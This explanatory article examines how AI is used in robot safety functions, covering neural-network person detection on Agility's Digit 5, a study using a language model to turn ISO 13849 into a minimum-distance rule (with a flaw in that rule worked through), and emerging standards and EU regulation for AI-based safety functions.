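Digit 5 depends on AI more directly, because it relies on the network to detect when it should stop. Suppose it meets a person ten times an hour and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure. The network could then miss at most one person in ten million to stay within the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million encounters without a miss, or three million hours of operation, which is 46 times Agility's total so far. SIL limits formally apply to random hardware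 failures, not to a network's mistakes, but the comparison shows how far testing is from giving the same confidence.

The best argument for using AI anyway is that the alternatives also have drawbacks. An owner whose forklift stops constantly is tempted to switch off the protection for good, and muting it only when cameras show an empty area would be safer. Agility proposes measuring how often its networks fail and why, then continuing to monitor them after deployment to catch conditions the developers did not anticipate. Both steps are sensible, but monitoring in the field finds some failures only after they have happened. A simple backstop, such as a low speed limit whenever any object is close, would reduce the harm from those failures and would not depend on recognizing people.

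### Turning a written standard into a check

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes using AI at a different point, while engineers are designing the supervisor. A language model is given the text of ISO 13849 and a description of the workplace. It identifies the quantities that matter and helps turn them into a formula, which engineers then have to verify. The language model is not used once the robot is running.

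The resulting rule is a minimum distance between the person and the robot:

$$d \ge v_{\text{max}}\,T_{\text{stop}} + 1.5\,d_{\text{brake}}$$

Here $v_{\text{max}}$ is the highest speed at which the robot and a person can approach each other, $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the time from camera image to stop signal, and $d_{\text{brake}}$ is the robot's braking distance. While the robot runs, a neural network finds people in the camera images and ordinary code checks the distance. If anyone is too close, the robot makes a category 1 stop.

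Two identical low-cost computers do this work in parallel. Each has its own memory, power supply and hardware watchdog timer, and they monitor each other through heartbeat messages and voltage measurements. In tests over 10,000 cycles, the average time to a stop signal was 35 to 40 ms, and the longest was 58 ms. Huang and colleagues treat the longest measured time as the worst case, but a longer delay is still possible, as the earlier timing tests on the Jetson showed.

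They also caused faults deliberately. The system detected a hung AI processor in about 2 ms, a voltage drop in 38 ms and a lost heartbeat in 52 ms. A sensor fault took about two seconds to detect, because they had set a long timeout to avoid false trips. A person and a robot approaching each other at 2.6 meters per second would close a gap of more than 5 meters in that time. The second computer is supposed to protect the person meanwhile, but it runs the same network on the same kind of chip, so both could miss the same person. Some faults required a restart of about 40 seconds, during which only one computer was running.

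A more basic problem is that the formula leaves out the distance a person walks while the robot brakes. For example, a robot moving at 1 meter per second that brakes at 2 meters per second squared has a braking distance of 25 centimeters. If a person is walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second and $T_{\text{stop}}$ is 58 ms, the formula gives a minimum distance of about 53 centimeters. This includes a 50% margin on the braking distance, but that margin adds only 12.5 centimeters, and the person walks 80 centimeters during the half second of braking. The minimum distance should be about 1.2 meters. At 53 centimeters, the two would meet while the robot was still moving at about 0.7 meters per second.

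Code that applies this formula perfectly would still be unsafe in that situation, because the specification doesn't fully capture what its writers intended. The same gap limits formal verification. A language model could make the gap easier to overlook, because its output looks like a finished translation of the standard. Used carefully, it could also help by listing requirements that an engineer had missed. Huang and colleagues measured response times and fault detection, but not how accurately the model interpreted the standard or how often the cameras missed a person. They describe the work as a path toward PL d and do not claim full certification.

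The researchers tested two more ambitious functions on a workstation, recognizing unusual objects and unusual human behavior. The average scores were 0.68 and 0.75, respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of recordings, the score for unusual objects was only 0.45. Such functions might add an early warning, but they are not ready to be used to control when a robot may keep moving.

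### The rules for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers three uses of AI. A network can be part of a safety function, as in Digit's human detection. Conventional safety functions can supervise a machine that AI controls, as in the Simplex architecture. AI can also help design a safety function, as in the proposal by Huang and colleagues. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a product cannot get an integrity level by following it.

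Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can set requirements. NVIDIA leads the group writing it, and Agility contributes. When NVIDIA launched Halos, it still described the specification as upcoming. Until it is finished, assessors have to judge AI in a safety function largely by standards written for conventional software and whatever evidence the manufacturer can provide.

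European law will change sooner. The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on January 20, 2027, and creates a high-risk category for safety functions that use AI, according to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to robot safety standards*. Manufacturers in that category need an assessment by an approved outside body and can't simply declare compliance themselves. The regulation describes the category as machine learning with "self-evolving" behavior, so it is open to dispute whether it covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

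Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so the question could soon matter for Digit 5. A network that never changes after delivery is easier to test and certify than one that keeps learning, but it can still fail to detect a person. Exempting it from outside assessment would make little sense for a robot that relies on it to determine when to stop.
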